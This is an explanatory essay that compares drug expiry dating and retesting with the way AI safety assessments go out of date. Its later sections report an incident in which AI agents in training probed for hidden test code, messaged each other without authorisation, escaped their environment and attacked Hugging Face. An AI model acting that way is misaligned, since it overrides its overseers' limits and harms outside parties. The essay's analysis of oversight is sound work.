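Other estimates of the savings vary widely. Pharmacy Times gives a range of $13 to $94 saved per dollar spent. A defence official told ProPublica that in 2016 the programme cost $3.1 million and saved the department $2.1 billion in replacements, which works out to about $677 per dollar. All the figures come from comparing the programme's cost with the price of drugs the military didn't have to buy. Some of those purchases are only delayed, since the military still has to replace each lot when it fails.

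The returns on testing are high because one set of tests can cover a very large lot. The military held so much ciprofloxacin that the manufacturer wouldn't take it back for credit, though it did so for civilian customers. The tablets originally expired in 1993, but by 2000 the FDA had extended the date to 2001. Porter told Clarke that testing sometimes isn't worth the cost if the military has too little of a drug.

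This is an obstacle for hospitals, which hold small amounts of many different lots. ProPublica puts US hospitals' losses from expired drugs at about $800 million a year. Four scientists who had worked on the FDA programme told its reporter that a similar system could work for hospital pharmacies, where staff control storage carefully. One laboratory could test each lot for all the hospitals that hold it, which would spread the cost.

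Another proposal is to apply the FDA's existing results to drugs in hospitals. That would be cheaper still, but because lots vary so much, it would be safe only for the lots the FDA had tested, and only if the hospitals had stored them equally well. When ProPublica asked the FDA about extending the programme to hospitals, the agency said it had no position.

### How the FDA extends dates now

The FDA still runs the retests, and SLEP is still open only to federal stockpiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023) explains that an extension applies only to drugs from the same lot in identical storage. Two boxes of the same medicine with the same printed date can therefore have different legal status if one stayed in a federal warehouse and the other went to a pharmacy.

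The first extension for drugs in the national stockpile is typically 12 to 24 months, according to ASPR's *Sustaining the Stockpile*. Managers remove any lot that fails. They stopped relabelling extended drugs in 2012, partly because it was slow and expensive and nobody could send the drugs out during the process. They now publish the new dates online or in letters to healthcare providers. The military's manual still calls for a new label on each item.

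States and cities can't join the programme, but the FDA has given them other ways to keep some of their stock. In 2019 it issued guidance on the tests that would support a longer date for doxycycline held in case of an anthrax attack. According to the FDA's *Expiration Dating Extension* page, Congress also gave the agency the power in 2013 to extend the dates of approved drugs stockpiled for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear emergencies. The agency can attach conditions on storage, sampling and retesting.

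Before it gained the power to extend expiry dates in 2013, the FDA often promised not to take enforcement action against people who used certain expired drugs. Drugs used under such a promise lose the liability protection that federal law gives to emergency medicines. In August 2024 the FDA moved its extensions for the influenza drugs Tamiflu and Relenza from this arrangement to the 2013 power, without changing the length of the extensions.

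The FDA has extended Tamiflu's expiry dates in steps as more data came in. In 2010 it accepted a limit of seven years from manufacture, which rose to ten in 2013, 15 in 2020 and 20 in 2022. The 20-year limit covers certain lots of the brand-name capsules in strategic stockpiles, but not generic versions. The limit for certain lots of Relenza is ten years, and the FDA doesn't expect to extend it further.

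A new product's first expiry date can be very short. Relying each time on data from the manufacturer, the FDA extended the refrigerated shelf life of Janssen's COVID-19 vaccine from three months to four and a half in June 2021, then to six, nine and finally eleven months by April 2022. A provider who threw out a vial after three months in May 2021 was following the best evidence available, though later tests showed that the vaccine kept for much longer.

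The FDA also sometimes asks companies to give their drugs longer shelf lives. At its request, the maker of Narcan, a nasal spray that reverses opioid overdoses, extended the shelf life of newly made sprays from three years to four in January 2024.

Extensions do end. In 2020 and 2021 the FDA advised emergency services to keep six lots of diazepam and pralidoxime autoinjectors that had passed their extended dates, in case new data supported a further extension. In January 2024 it announced that no further extensions were possible for any of the nerve-agent autoinjector lots on its list and told holders to dispose of them.

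## Nitroglycerin, insulin and other drugs with little margin

The 88% figure from the FDA's retests doesn't apply to nitroglycerin or insulin, because neither is among the 122 products that Lyon and colleagues list. Both are common examples of drugs that people shouldn't use after expiry, and *Use of Expired Drugs* puts them in that group with epinephrine and tetracycline. The FDA did test epinephrine and tetracycline, with mixed results.

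"Little margin" may mean any of four things about a drug. It may mean that the drug decays quickly, which tends to leave a short stability margin, or that the patient can't tolerate much error in the dose, so the therapeutic margin is narrow. It may also mean that the patient wouldn't notice a weak dose until too late, or that the drug breaks down into something toxic.

A drug can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. Losing a fifth of its strength in a year may not matter to a patient who would do nearly as well on a smaller dose. A pill that keeps almost all its strength may still contain too much of a toxic by-product. Anyone who argues for a short expiry date, on a drug or an AI certificate, therefore needs to say which margin is narrow.

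### Nitroglycerin tablets on the shelf and in the pocket

Nitroglycerin relieves angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart. The patient puts a small tablet under the tongue when an attack starts. The drug is an oily liquid that evaporates easily, so a tablet can lose strength without chemical breakdown. In *Stability Study of Nitroglycerin Sublingual Tablets*, Page, Carson and colleagues (1975) followed tablets from six firms for a year. The tablets lost strength, though more slowly in a refrigerator. The nitroglycerin didn't degrade, which is consistent with evaporation.

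In older tablets, nitroglycerin vapour could also move from one tablet to another, leaving some too weak and others too strong. *Nitroglycerin Sublingual Tablets II* (Fusari, 1973) reported that conventional tablets often differed markedly in dose within a month. It also described new, stabilised tablets whose doses stayed uniform for long periods, even at 37 and 45°C. Tablets with uniform doses can still all grow weaker together.

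Doctors and pharmacists still commonly tell patients to replace their nitroglycerin tablets every three to six months. InpharmD's review *How long is sublingual nitroglycerin good for in the bottle after opening?* cites a 1974 study that suggested throwing tablets away five months after opening the bottle. In *Open-Label Study of the Stability of Sublingual Nitroglycerin Tablets* (2018), Nawarskas, Koury and colleagues objected that the advice predates the modern tablet, and they tested how long that tablet lasts in ordinary use.

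They kept bottles of 25 and 100 tablets in five places for up to 34 months and measured the potency at intervals, with 90% as the minimum:

| Where they kept the bottles | Bottle of 25 | Bottle of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 25°C and 60% humidity | Met the standard until the expiry date | Met the standard until the expiry date |
| Laboratory shelf | Met the standard until the expiry date | Met the standard until the expiry date |
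| Purse | Met the standard for more than two years | Met the standard for more than two years |
| Trouser pocket | Met the standard for two years | Below standard at 12 months |
| 40°C and 75% humidity | Below standard within two to six months | Below standard within two to six months |

The researchers suspected that body heat and tablets knocking against each other caused the damage in the pocket. In a follow-up that InpharmD describes, 16 people carried temperature loggers, and their trouser pockets were about 9°C warmer than their bags. Empty space in the bottle matters too, because the drug can evaporate into it. But the team opened the large bottles once a week and the small ones once a month, which may explain part of the difference between them.

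The pocket results come from one researcher's trousers and the purse results from one assistant's purse, both in Arizona's dry climate. The team tested a single brand and didn't publish its potency measurements. The 12-month figure is therefore a reason for caution about carrying the drug in a pocket, but it isn't a reliable limit for every patient.

Still, tablets with the same printed date lasted until that date on a shelf but failed well over a year before it in a pocket. The date wasn't strictly wrong, since a warm pocket doesn't meet the label's storage conditions. Pfizer's *NITROSTAT* (2018), the label for a stabilised tablet, specifies 20 to 25°C in the original glass bottle, tightly capped. But people with angina have to carry their tablets, and for the many who will use a pocket, the printed date can be too generous. The three-to-six-month rule is too cautious for someone who keeps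 them in a purse. Nawarskas and colleagues would base the refill schedule on each patient's habits. Their study ended at the expiry date, so it can't show how long well-kept tablets last beyond it.

A nitroglycerin tablet that has lost some of its strength may still work. Pfizer sells tablets of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 mg, and a 0.4 mg tablet that has lost a quarter of its strength contains as much of the drug as a fresh 0.3 mg one. The patient can also take another tablet after five minutes, up to three in 15 minutes.

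The greater problem is that patients discover only during an attack that their tablets are weak. A tablet may burn or tingle under the tongue, but this isn't a reliable sign of strength, according to a label reproduced by DrugCentral, an online drug database. If the pain continues, the patient can't tell whether the tablets are weak or the heart problem is more serious than usual. Pfizer advises patients on its label to seek prompt medical attention if three tablets don't help.

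### Insulin in the heat

Insulin controls blood sugar, and people with type 1 diabetes need injections of it to survive. The printed date applies to unopened insulin in a refrigerator, and a much shorter limit begins when the patient opens the container. Recommendations for this shorter limit range from 10 to 45 days, according to Cochrane's *Temperature and storage conditions for human insulin*, a systematic review with evidence up to July 2023.

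The printed date may also reflect a legal limit. The version of the Government of Canada's *Food and Drug Regulations* (2006) in force until June 2025 required the expiry date of one long-acting insulin to be no later than two years after filling. Like the FDA's cap on extrapolation, such a limit makes the date a poor guide to how fast the insulin decays.

Insulin is a protein, and heat can ruin it by changing its shape. Manufacturers add zinc, which holds the molecules together in stable groups of six. Heating or shaking breaks up the groups, and the separate molecules can then unfold and join into insoluble fibres that have no effect on blood sugar. *Heat-stability study of various insulin types in tropical temperature conditions* (Kaufmann, Boulle and colleagues, 2021) explains this process and reports an experiment based on conditions in a refugee camp in northern Kenya.

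The temperature in a patient's home in the camp rose and fell between about 25 and 37°C each day. The researchers reproduced this cycle in an incubator and found no meaningful loss of insulin after 12 weeks, three times the usual four-week period of use. Insulin that a patient had kept at home there for four weeks also worked normally in tests on liver cells.

Constant heat did far more damage. At a steady 31°C, the insulins lost 5 to 13.5% in four weeks and 12 to 19% in eight. At 37°C, one common type lost 15.4% in one week and another lost 12.5% in two. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the cooler hours of the daily cycle may let partly unfolded molecules recover before they clump together. If so, a test at constant temperature could make insulin look much less durable than it is in a patient's home.

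Other results at constant temperature don't agree. *Effect of temperature on the potency & pharmacological action of insulin* (2009), an Indian study, found losses of 14 to 18% after 28 days at 32 and 37°C, and the heated insulin no longer lowered blood sugar significantly in rabbits. But the manufacturer Novo Nordisk gave Cochrane's reviewers data showing a loss of under 3% after a month at 37°C and under 9% after three months. Cochrane concluded from company data that people without reliable refrigeration can keep unopened human insulin for up to six months at 25°C or two months at 37°C. The disagreement is hard to settle because the reviewers had no validated way to rate the certainty of laboratory studies.

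In a pilot study in India, six families stored unopened insulin at home without refrigeration during the summer. After four months, all but three of the human insulin vials tested in one laboratory had at least 95% of the potency of refrigerated samples, and those three had at least 92%, according to HCPLive's *Study: Insulin Shelf Life Could Be 4 Times Longer than Previously Reported*. Clay pots cooled by evaporation reduced the average potency loss from 3.6% to 0.5%.

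These studies tested insulin that had been kept too warm, and there is very little published testing of insulin refrigerated past its printed date. Cochrane's review covers storage temperature and time in use, and its only clinical study measured the blood sugar of eight healthy volunteers. Insulin loses only a few per cent of its strength in six months at 25°C, so refrigerated insulin may well stay strong for some time after expiry. But that is a guess from warmer conditions, and nobody has checked it with anything like the FDA's lot-by-lot retests.

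### The disputed insulin vials

It briefly seemed that even in-date insulin from American pharmacies might be badly degraded. The pharmacist Alan Carter and a colleague tested 18 vials and published the results online in December 2017. Johnson (2018) reported for the Associated Press, in *Insulin quality questions have diabetes experts scrambling*, that the vials contained on average less than half the insulin stated on the label and that none met the required minimum. Carter thought the insulin might have got too warm between the factory and the pharmacy.

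Experts doubted the result. One told Johnson that if it were true, emergency rooms would be full of people with uncontrolled diabetes. Another said that laboratories normally used Carter's method on blood, and that it would miss much of the insulin in a vial because the molecules cluster there.

A much larger study contradicted Carter's result. Garrett, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Commercially Available Insulin Products Demonstrate Stability Throughout the Cold Supply Chain*, bought 174 samples in five regions of the United States. All contained within 5% of the right amount of insulin when measured by the standard methods.

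The team then repeated Carter's method and got low readings for the same products. The method adds a known amount of cow insulin to each sample as a reference, but the extraction step recovered far more of the cow insulin than of the human insulin, so the readings for human insulin were too low. The researchers calculated that one part of this error was enough to lower the result by 25%. That wouldn't fully explain Carter's average, but their direct measurements make a widespread shortage of active insulin very unlikely. They had bought these samples in winter, and a follow-up, *Commercially Available Insulin Products Demonstrate Consistency With Product Labeling Throughout All Seasons* (2022), extended the finding to the rest of the year.

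Carter's study is therefore poor evidence that insulin decays before its date, and better evidence that a retest can fail a sound product if the laboratory uses the wrong method.

### Why a small error in insulin matters

The main argument for caution with old insulin is that patients are sensitive to small changes in dose. Aaron Kowalski of JDRF, a diabetes research charity, told Johnson that a dose only slightly off "can have huge consequences". The official standard is correspondingly strict. DrugFuture's *Insulin Injection*, a copy of an entry in the US Pharmacopeia, requires between 95 and 105% of the labelled potency, rather than the usual minimum of 90%.

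A weak vial can also cause an overdose later. Suppose a patient normally injects 10 units, but the insulin has fallen to 80% of its strength. The patient gets the effect of 8 units, sees high blood sugar and raises the dose to 12.5 units, which restores the usual effect. The next vial is at full strength, so 12.5 units is 25% too much. HCPLive's *Adulterated insulin vials dangerous and counterproductive*, a commentary on Carter's study, warns that this could push blood sugar dangerously low.

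Patients have some chance of noticing spoiled insulin, since many measure their blood sugar regularly. Vaya Health's *Insulin Storage and Expiration* (2024), a handout for patients, lists unexplained high readings, clumps, strings and discolouration as signs of spoilage. Cloudiness is a warning sign in most insulins but normal in some intermediate-acting ones. A large meal or a missed dose can also cause high readings, and doctors usually suspect those first.

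The breakdown products may also cause harm. Kaufmann and colleagues say clumped insulin can provoke an immune response, and cite a finding that 30% of patients on insulin had antibodies against one form of joined insulin molecule. The clumps can also block injection equipment. The evidence doesn't show how much expired insulin contributes to either problem.

### Epinephrine after its date

Epinephrine (adrenaline) treats anaphylaxis, an allergic reaction that can kill within minutes. The FDA's retests are good evidence that it keeps badly. The agency refused to extend 16 of 33 lots of epinephrine cartridges, all because of the amount of active ingredient. It extended the other 17 by an average of 22 months, a third of the average for all drugs in the programme.

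Manufacturers sell the anaesthetic lidocaine both with and without epinephrine. The FDA extended the expiry dates of 14 of 15 lots of lidocaine alone. It refused to extend eight of nine lots of the combination, each time because of the epinephrine.

Tests of the autoinjectors that people with allergies carry look more encouraging. AAAAI's *Epinephrine Auto-injectors Retain High Levels of Epinephrine Years After Expiration Date* (2019), a news release from an American association of allergy specialists, describes a study of 46 devices between one and 168 months past their dates. Of these, 37 still had at least 90% of their epinephrine, including every device up to 30 months past its date. Lynn Kassel, who led the study, concluded that the current dates are too early.

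The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. The FDA looked a year ahead, whereas Kassel's team measured only how much epinephrine each device contained on the day it was tested. The containers also differed, and Kassel's devices came from volunteers, so they weren't a representative sample.

Kassel's 30-month result doesn't hold for every device. In a 2017 study of 40 expired EpiPens that NEJM Journal Watch summarises, all had at least 80% of the labelled dose, but only 24 had at least 90%. Four of the nine children's devices were below 90%, although none of the nine was more than 30 months past its date. Much older devices can be far weaker. Charlton and colleagues include a study of 23 autoinjectors between one and 17 years past their dates, in which the weakest had about 5% of the usual concentration.

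Heat makes the printed date less reliable for epinephrine too. *Emergency allergy shots less effective after heat exposure* (Mathias, 2018, Reuters Health) reports that researchers warned patients not to leave autoinjectors in a car on a hot day.

Even so, a weakened dose may be much better than none. An adult autoinjector with 80% of its 0.3 mg left delivers about 0.24 mg, more than the full 0.15 mg in a child's device. That may not be enough for every adult, but somebody having a severe reaction may have no other epinephrine. Charlton and colleagues also found no evidence of harmful breakdown products in the emergency drugs they reviewed.

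Cantrell, who also led the 2017 study, told CNN that people with nothing else should "certainly use the expired epinephrine", according to Drug Discovery and Development. The allergy charity FARE makes a similar point in *Expired Epinephrine Can Still Save Lives* and wants schools to keep expired autoinjectors until they have new ones.

The argument applies to an emergency, not to deciding whether to buy a replacement. It also depends on epinephrine being a rescue drug. A person with diabetes who has only old insulin may also be better off using it than going without, but they have to choose a dose several times a day, which is harder when they don't know the insulin's strength.

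The owner of an autoinjector can't measure how much epinephrine is left in it and may learn that it is too weak only during an allergic reaction. All eight epinephrine studies in the review by Charlton and colleagues were done in laboratories, and none measured how well patients recovered.

### Tetracycline and toxic breakdown products

The usual concern about an expired drug is that it won't work, but with tetracycline, an antibiotic, the concern is that it could injure the kidneys. Several doctors described patients who took badly stored capsules and developed a form of Fanconi syndrome, in which the kidneys let useful substances such as glucose escape into the urine. In *Renal Toxicity of Tetracycline Degradation Products*, Benitz and Diermeier cite these reports, note that the damage was reversible, and investigate whether the drug's breakdown products could cause something similar in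 animals.

Such harm seems to be rare. Charlton and colleagues' example of toxicity from expired medicine is a few reports about tetracycline by-products, which may include the one case that Cantrell knew of. If he was right to blame an inactive ingredient, versions without it may be safer, but a patient with old capsules is unlikely to know which kind they have.

The FDA's retests show that a drug with a risk of toxicity doesn't necessarily have a short shelf life. All 11 lots of tetracycline capsules passed the first test, and the average extension was 50 months. Four lots failed later, two because they no longer dissolved properly and two because of the breakdown product 4-epianhydrotetracycline, 38 and 54 months after their original dates. Nobody could have detected the breakdown product by looking at the capsules, and they might have passed a test of potency alone.

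The related antibiotic doxycycline did even better. The FDA extended the expiry dates of 166 of 169 lots of doxycycline tablets and refused two of the other three because of an impurity. The results therefore don't support a warning against all old tetracyclines, provided that somebody tests each lot for the relevant by-products.

### The four drugs compared

| Drug | How long it lasts | Tolerance of a weak dose | Whether the user would notice | Toxic breakdown products |
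|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitroglycerin | Until its date at 25°C; two to six months at 40°C and high humidity; little evidence after expiry | Moderate, since the patient can take up to three tablets | Usually only during an attack | Little sign of any; the drug mainly evaporates |
| Insulin | Six months unopened at 25°C with little loss; hardly any tests after expiry | Low, since small errors affect blood sugar | Possibly, from blood sugar readings or clumps | Clumped insulin may cause immune reactions |
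| Epinephrine | Varies widely; the FDA refused 16 of 33 cartridge lots, but 37 of 46 expired autoinjectors had at least 90% | Fairly high if the alternative is no dose | Possibly not until an emergency | No evidence of harm in the studies reviewed |
| Tetracycline | All 11 lots passed the FDA's first test; four failed later | Depends on the infection; the retests didn't measure it | Unlikely before the patient falls ill | Yes, with a few reports of reversible kidney injury |

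## How AI safety assessments go out of date

A drug fails its specification because the drug has changed, but an AI assessment can become wrong even if the model stays the same. The model is the trained network in an AI system, which also includes instructions, software, data sources and tools.

Five kinds of change can make a sound assessment untrue. The developer may update the system, or its users, data or tools may change. People may learn how to get the same model to do more. Attackers may improve, and the test behind the assessment may become less informative or prove to have been flawed. Of these changes, only some updates alter the model itself.

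Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". This is their judgement rather than a measurement, and the evidence suggests that some conclusions go out of date much faster than others.

### Updates to the system

An update may replace the model, train it further or change only the software around it. Some systems also keep learning from the data they receive, so they change without a new release. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, interviewed 26 experts about how such changes complicate assessment. One difficulty is that an assessor who notices a change in behaviour can't easily tell whether the developer intended it. The interviews took place between August and November 2022, before general-purpose chatbots were common, and only four of the experts were assessors. The study is therefore more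 useful as a list of problems than as evidence about current systems.

A provider may replace a product's model with a far more capable one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test with 731 public tasks, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Suppose an assessor had certified at the start of that period that a product couldn't do most of these tasks. If the provider always switched to the latest model, the finding would have been false within eight months.

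The best score on another programming test, SWE-bench Verified, rose much more slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn its support for both tests, so neither figure is a reliable measure of how fast models improve.

Further training can change how a model behaves as well as what it can do. In July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that as the run went on, the agents probed for hidden files and test code more often and unauthorised messages between agents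 became more common.

A check near the start of that run would have given too favourable a picture of the finished model. But OpenAI never meant to release this model, and it had no certificate, so the case doesn't show how often an update makes an approved product unsafe. Zhao argues in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* that a certification process lasting several years can't work for developers who release new models weekly or even daily, but gives no data on how many of those releases would overturn a safety finding.

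### New users, data and tools

A model can become less accurate when the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. The grocery delivery service Instacart used an algorithm to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. Brecker and colleagues recount that an assessment had found its predictions reliable, but in March 2020 their accuracy fell suddenly from 93% to 61%. The pandemic had changed how people shopped. An annual certificate issued that January would have been wrong by March but would have stayed in force for about nine more months.

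The property company Zillow had a similar problem with an algorithm it used to value houses before buying them. Nobody had adjusted the algorithm to changes in the market, so it overestimated what the houses were worth. The company noticed late, lost $304 million and shut the system down in November 2021.

These cases are old and involve simple prediction systems, and the harm was commercial. They show that a change in data can make an assessment out of date within weeks, but the pandemic was an extreme event, so regulators can't use it to estimate how long assessments normally last. A slower drift in customers' habits would have done less damage each month and might have taken longer to notice.

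How people use a device matters too. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024, matched to reports of problems in the United States and safety notices from 18 European countries. The most common problem among recalled devices was usage, which includes people not using the software as the manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%).

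That gap probably exaggerates the effect. Widely used devices attract more reports of every kind, and a manufacturer may blame users for a confusing design. After adjusting for other features of the devices, Ren and colleagues estimate that a usage problem roughly tripled the rate of recall, but plausible values range from no effect to a more than tenfold increase.

### Getting more out of the same model

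A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. A user can write better instructions, give the model more computing time to reason or let it make many attempts. Programmers can also improve the "scaffold", the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of a long task. None of these changes alters the model itself, but they may let it do things it couldn't do when the assessor tested it.

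The July incident at OpenAI shows how much computing time can matter. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI found that the agents rarely gave up, and that as they used more reasoning effort, some tried increasingly risky strategies outside the limits of the task. Agents using an extremely large amount of it drove most of the incident.

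An assessor who had tested the same model on easier tasks, or with a smaller budget, could have accurately reported that it stayed within bounds. That finding would have become unreliable as soon as somebody raised the budget. OpenAI was also running the model with weaker safeguards than it uses for public products, so the incident doesn't show what a customer would have seen.

A direct study of this problem would retest one unchanged model every few months with the best methods then available. Ordinary rankings can't substitute for such a study because testers improve their methods over time. For example, the research group Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for one programming test in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. If a model tested after the upgrade outscored an older model tested before it, part of the gain might have come from the scaffold.

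### Stronger attackers

A safeguard that stops today's attackers may not stop next year's. In autumn 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre changed its public account of the threat within weeks. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The position was much the same on 3 November, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

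Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) explains that the attackers used software built for security testers, which lets an AI model carry out an attack by itself. They combined it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

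The rise had therefore been under way for up to 12 weeks before the agency announced it. An assessor who relied on official information in early November would have been out of date. Martin gives no count of the attacks, so the size of the increase is unclear.

Much of the older security advice held up. The NCSC found that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though future versions might be stealthier.

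After this change, a security certificate would still be mostly sound if the company had fixed its weaknesses, but it might not be if the assessor had accepted a few weaknesses because attackers were unlikely to find them. The agency warns that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found by attackers in minutes.

On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the institute had planted no flaw. AI's hacking ability can jump when a developer finishes a new model, even if the number of attacks grows gradually.

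All of this concerns attacks on organisations in general, not on certified AI systems. It is most relevant to the parts of an AI audit that cover information security, such as whether a thief could steal the model.

### Tests that wear out

An assessment can also go out of date because its test does. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair a fault in real software, given a description of the fault. The model passes if its code passes checks that it can't see. OpenAI published the test in August 2024, keeping 500 of 1,699 candidate problems after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one. Other developers widely adopted it. In February 2026, 18 months after publishing it, OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores on the test and advised others to do the same.

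One reason was that many of the checks were wrong. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified the faults they reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In 49 of these, the checks were too strict. One check required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 26, the checks covered features that the description didn't specify.

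People could easily misquote the 59.4%, as they did the 88% from the FDA's retests. It applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, which are more likely than the rest to contain faults. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the whole test, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of the problems.

The flaws were there from the start, but they mattered more as models improved. When a model fails most of the 500 problems, 82 flawed ones make little difference to its ranking. The best model in February 2026 scored 80.9%, so it failed about 95 problems, and flaws in the test could have caused many of those failures.

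The other reason was contamination, which means that a model's training data included the test questions or answers. The problems came from public software projects that AI developers use as training data. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. It then used one model to send varied prompts to three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

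Overly strict checks make a model look weaker than it is, while contamination makes it look stronger. For safety, underestimating a model is usually the more dangerous error. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses measures of programming ability to help judge whether a model needs extra safeguards. A model that fails because of bad checks might seem not to need them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks as suspect. OpenAI then had AI agents examine those tasks under human supervision, and separately asked five engineers to review each one. The supervised agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so the company estimated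 that about 30% of the test was broken.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people measure its models, but it wasn't alone in doubting SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied answers from the software projects' histories.

The periods of between five and 18 months measure how long OpenAI took to lose confidence in the tests, not how long the tests were sound. Many of the faults were there from the start. A renewal rule would also do little good if the assessor ran the same test again. Carter's insulin study had a similar problem because an unsuitable laboratory method gave low readings for sound vials.

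### Sudden and gradual changes

| Change | Has the model changed? | How it usually arrives | Who is likely to notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Often | At once for customers, on the day of release | The provider |
| New users, data or tools | No | Gradually, unless there is a shock or somebody connects a new tool | The organisation using the system, if it tracks results |
| Better use of the same model | No | In steps, as people find new methods or spend more on computing | Users and outside testers |
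| Stronger attackers | No | Attacks increase gradually, but a new model or tool can add abilities at once | Victims and security agencies |
| Worn-out or flawed test | No | Contamination builds up gradually, while the discovery of a flaw is sudden | Whoever audits the test |

A fixed term suits gradual change best. If a system's accuracy falls by a steady amount each month, an assessor can estimate when the accuracy will become unacceptable and set the expiry date before then. When the change is sudden, a fixed date only limits how long the outdated certificate stays in force. If the change is equally likely on any day of a one-year term, the certificate will be wrong for six months on average before it lapses. With a five-year term, the average is two and a half years.

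### How soon manufacturers recall medical AI

To base a certificate's term on evidence, a regulator would need to know how many assessments fail in each year after they are made. The closest figures come from recalls of AI medical devices. In the United States, nearly all such devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) process, which doesn't require a new trial on patients.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 (6.3%) of the devices. Seventy-nine of the recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. They also estimated how many devices would go without a recall for a given time, adjusting for how long each had been on the market.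 The last column below is derived from those estimates.

| Time since clearance | Devices with no recall by the end | First recalls per year, among devices with none so far |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| Second and third years | 93.5% | About 1.6% |
| Fourth and fifth years | 91.8% | About 0.9% |

Most of the devices were not recalled, so in that sense their original clearance held up. The risk of a first recall was highest in the first year and fell afterwards, but it should have risen if the devices had become less safe with age. The decline suggests that many faults were present at clearance and came to light once hospitals began using the devices.

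A fixed expiry date looks inefficient for these devices. A one-year limit would have come too late for 43% of the recalls. The FDA would then have had to reassess all the remaining devices, though only about one in 31 would have had a first recall in the next two years. A check a few months after release might catch more faults for the same effort. Lee and colleagues suggest either testing devices on patients in advance or making clearances lapse unless the manufacturer supplies data confirming that the device works. The second idea is a sunset clause, but its purpose is to fill a gap in the original evidence.

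Ren and colleagues found a lower recall rate and somewhat later recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices (4.8%). The median recall came 458 days (about 15 months) after authorisation, and the middle half came between nine months and three years after it. These times are probably too short, because many of the devices were new when the study ended and any late recalls hadn't happened yet.

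Neither study gives a failure rate for AI itself. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices, so faulty hardware may explain many of the recalls. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of their 182 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors, which may not all have come from the AI either. Only two recalls fall under changes after release in their classification, but they didn't count software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls, so the figures can't show that updates are harmless.

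A recall also depends on someone noticing and reporting a fault, and faults in a device that few hospitals use may go unnoticed. None of the researchers retested the devices the way the FDA retested stockpiled drugs. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it couldn't confirm the numbers in the study by Lee and colleagues, although the two research teams' totals are fairly close.

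Both teams found fewer recalls among devices with better initial evidence. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 2.6% of devices with a published clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. The difference shrinks after adjustment for other features. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated risk of recall in the first year was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Careful companies may also be more likely to run studies and to build good devices.

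The recall figures could help a regulator decide when to check a new medical device, but they don't show how long AI certificates in general should last. A chatbot provider can change its model far more often than most manufacturers change a scanner.

### Assessments that were incomplete from the start

Some assessments are wrong when they are made, rather than going out of date later. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had dealt with part of the problem. Agents in training had been using one of its internal services to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May. OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation on 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. They closed the weaknesses they knew about and later rebuilt the service. Hacking tests then resumed.

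OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of that response didn't know how significant the messages between agents were. By 8 July agents had found new ways to communicate and get online, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. An expiry date wouldn't have helped, because the decision to resume was based on incomplete information from the first day. A reviewer who asked what other teams had noticed might have found what was missing.

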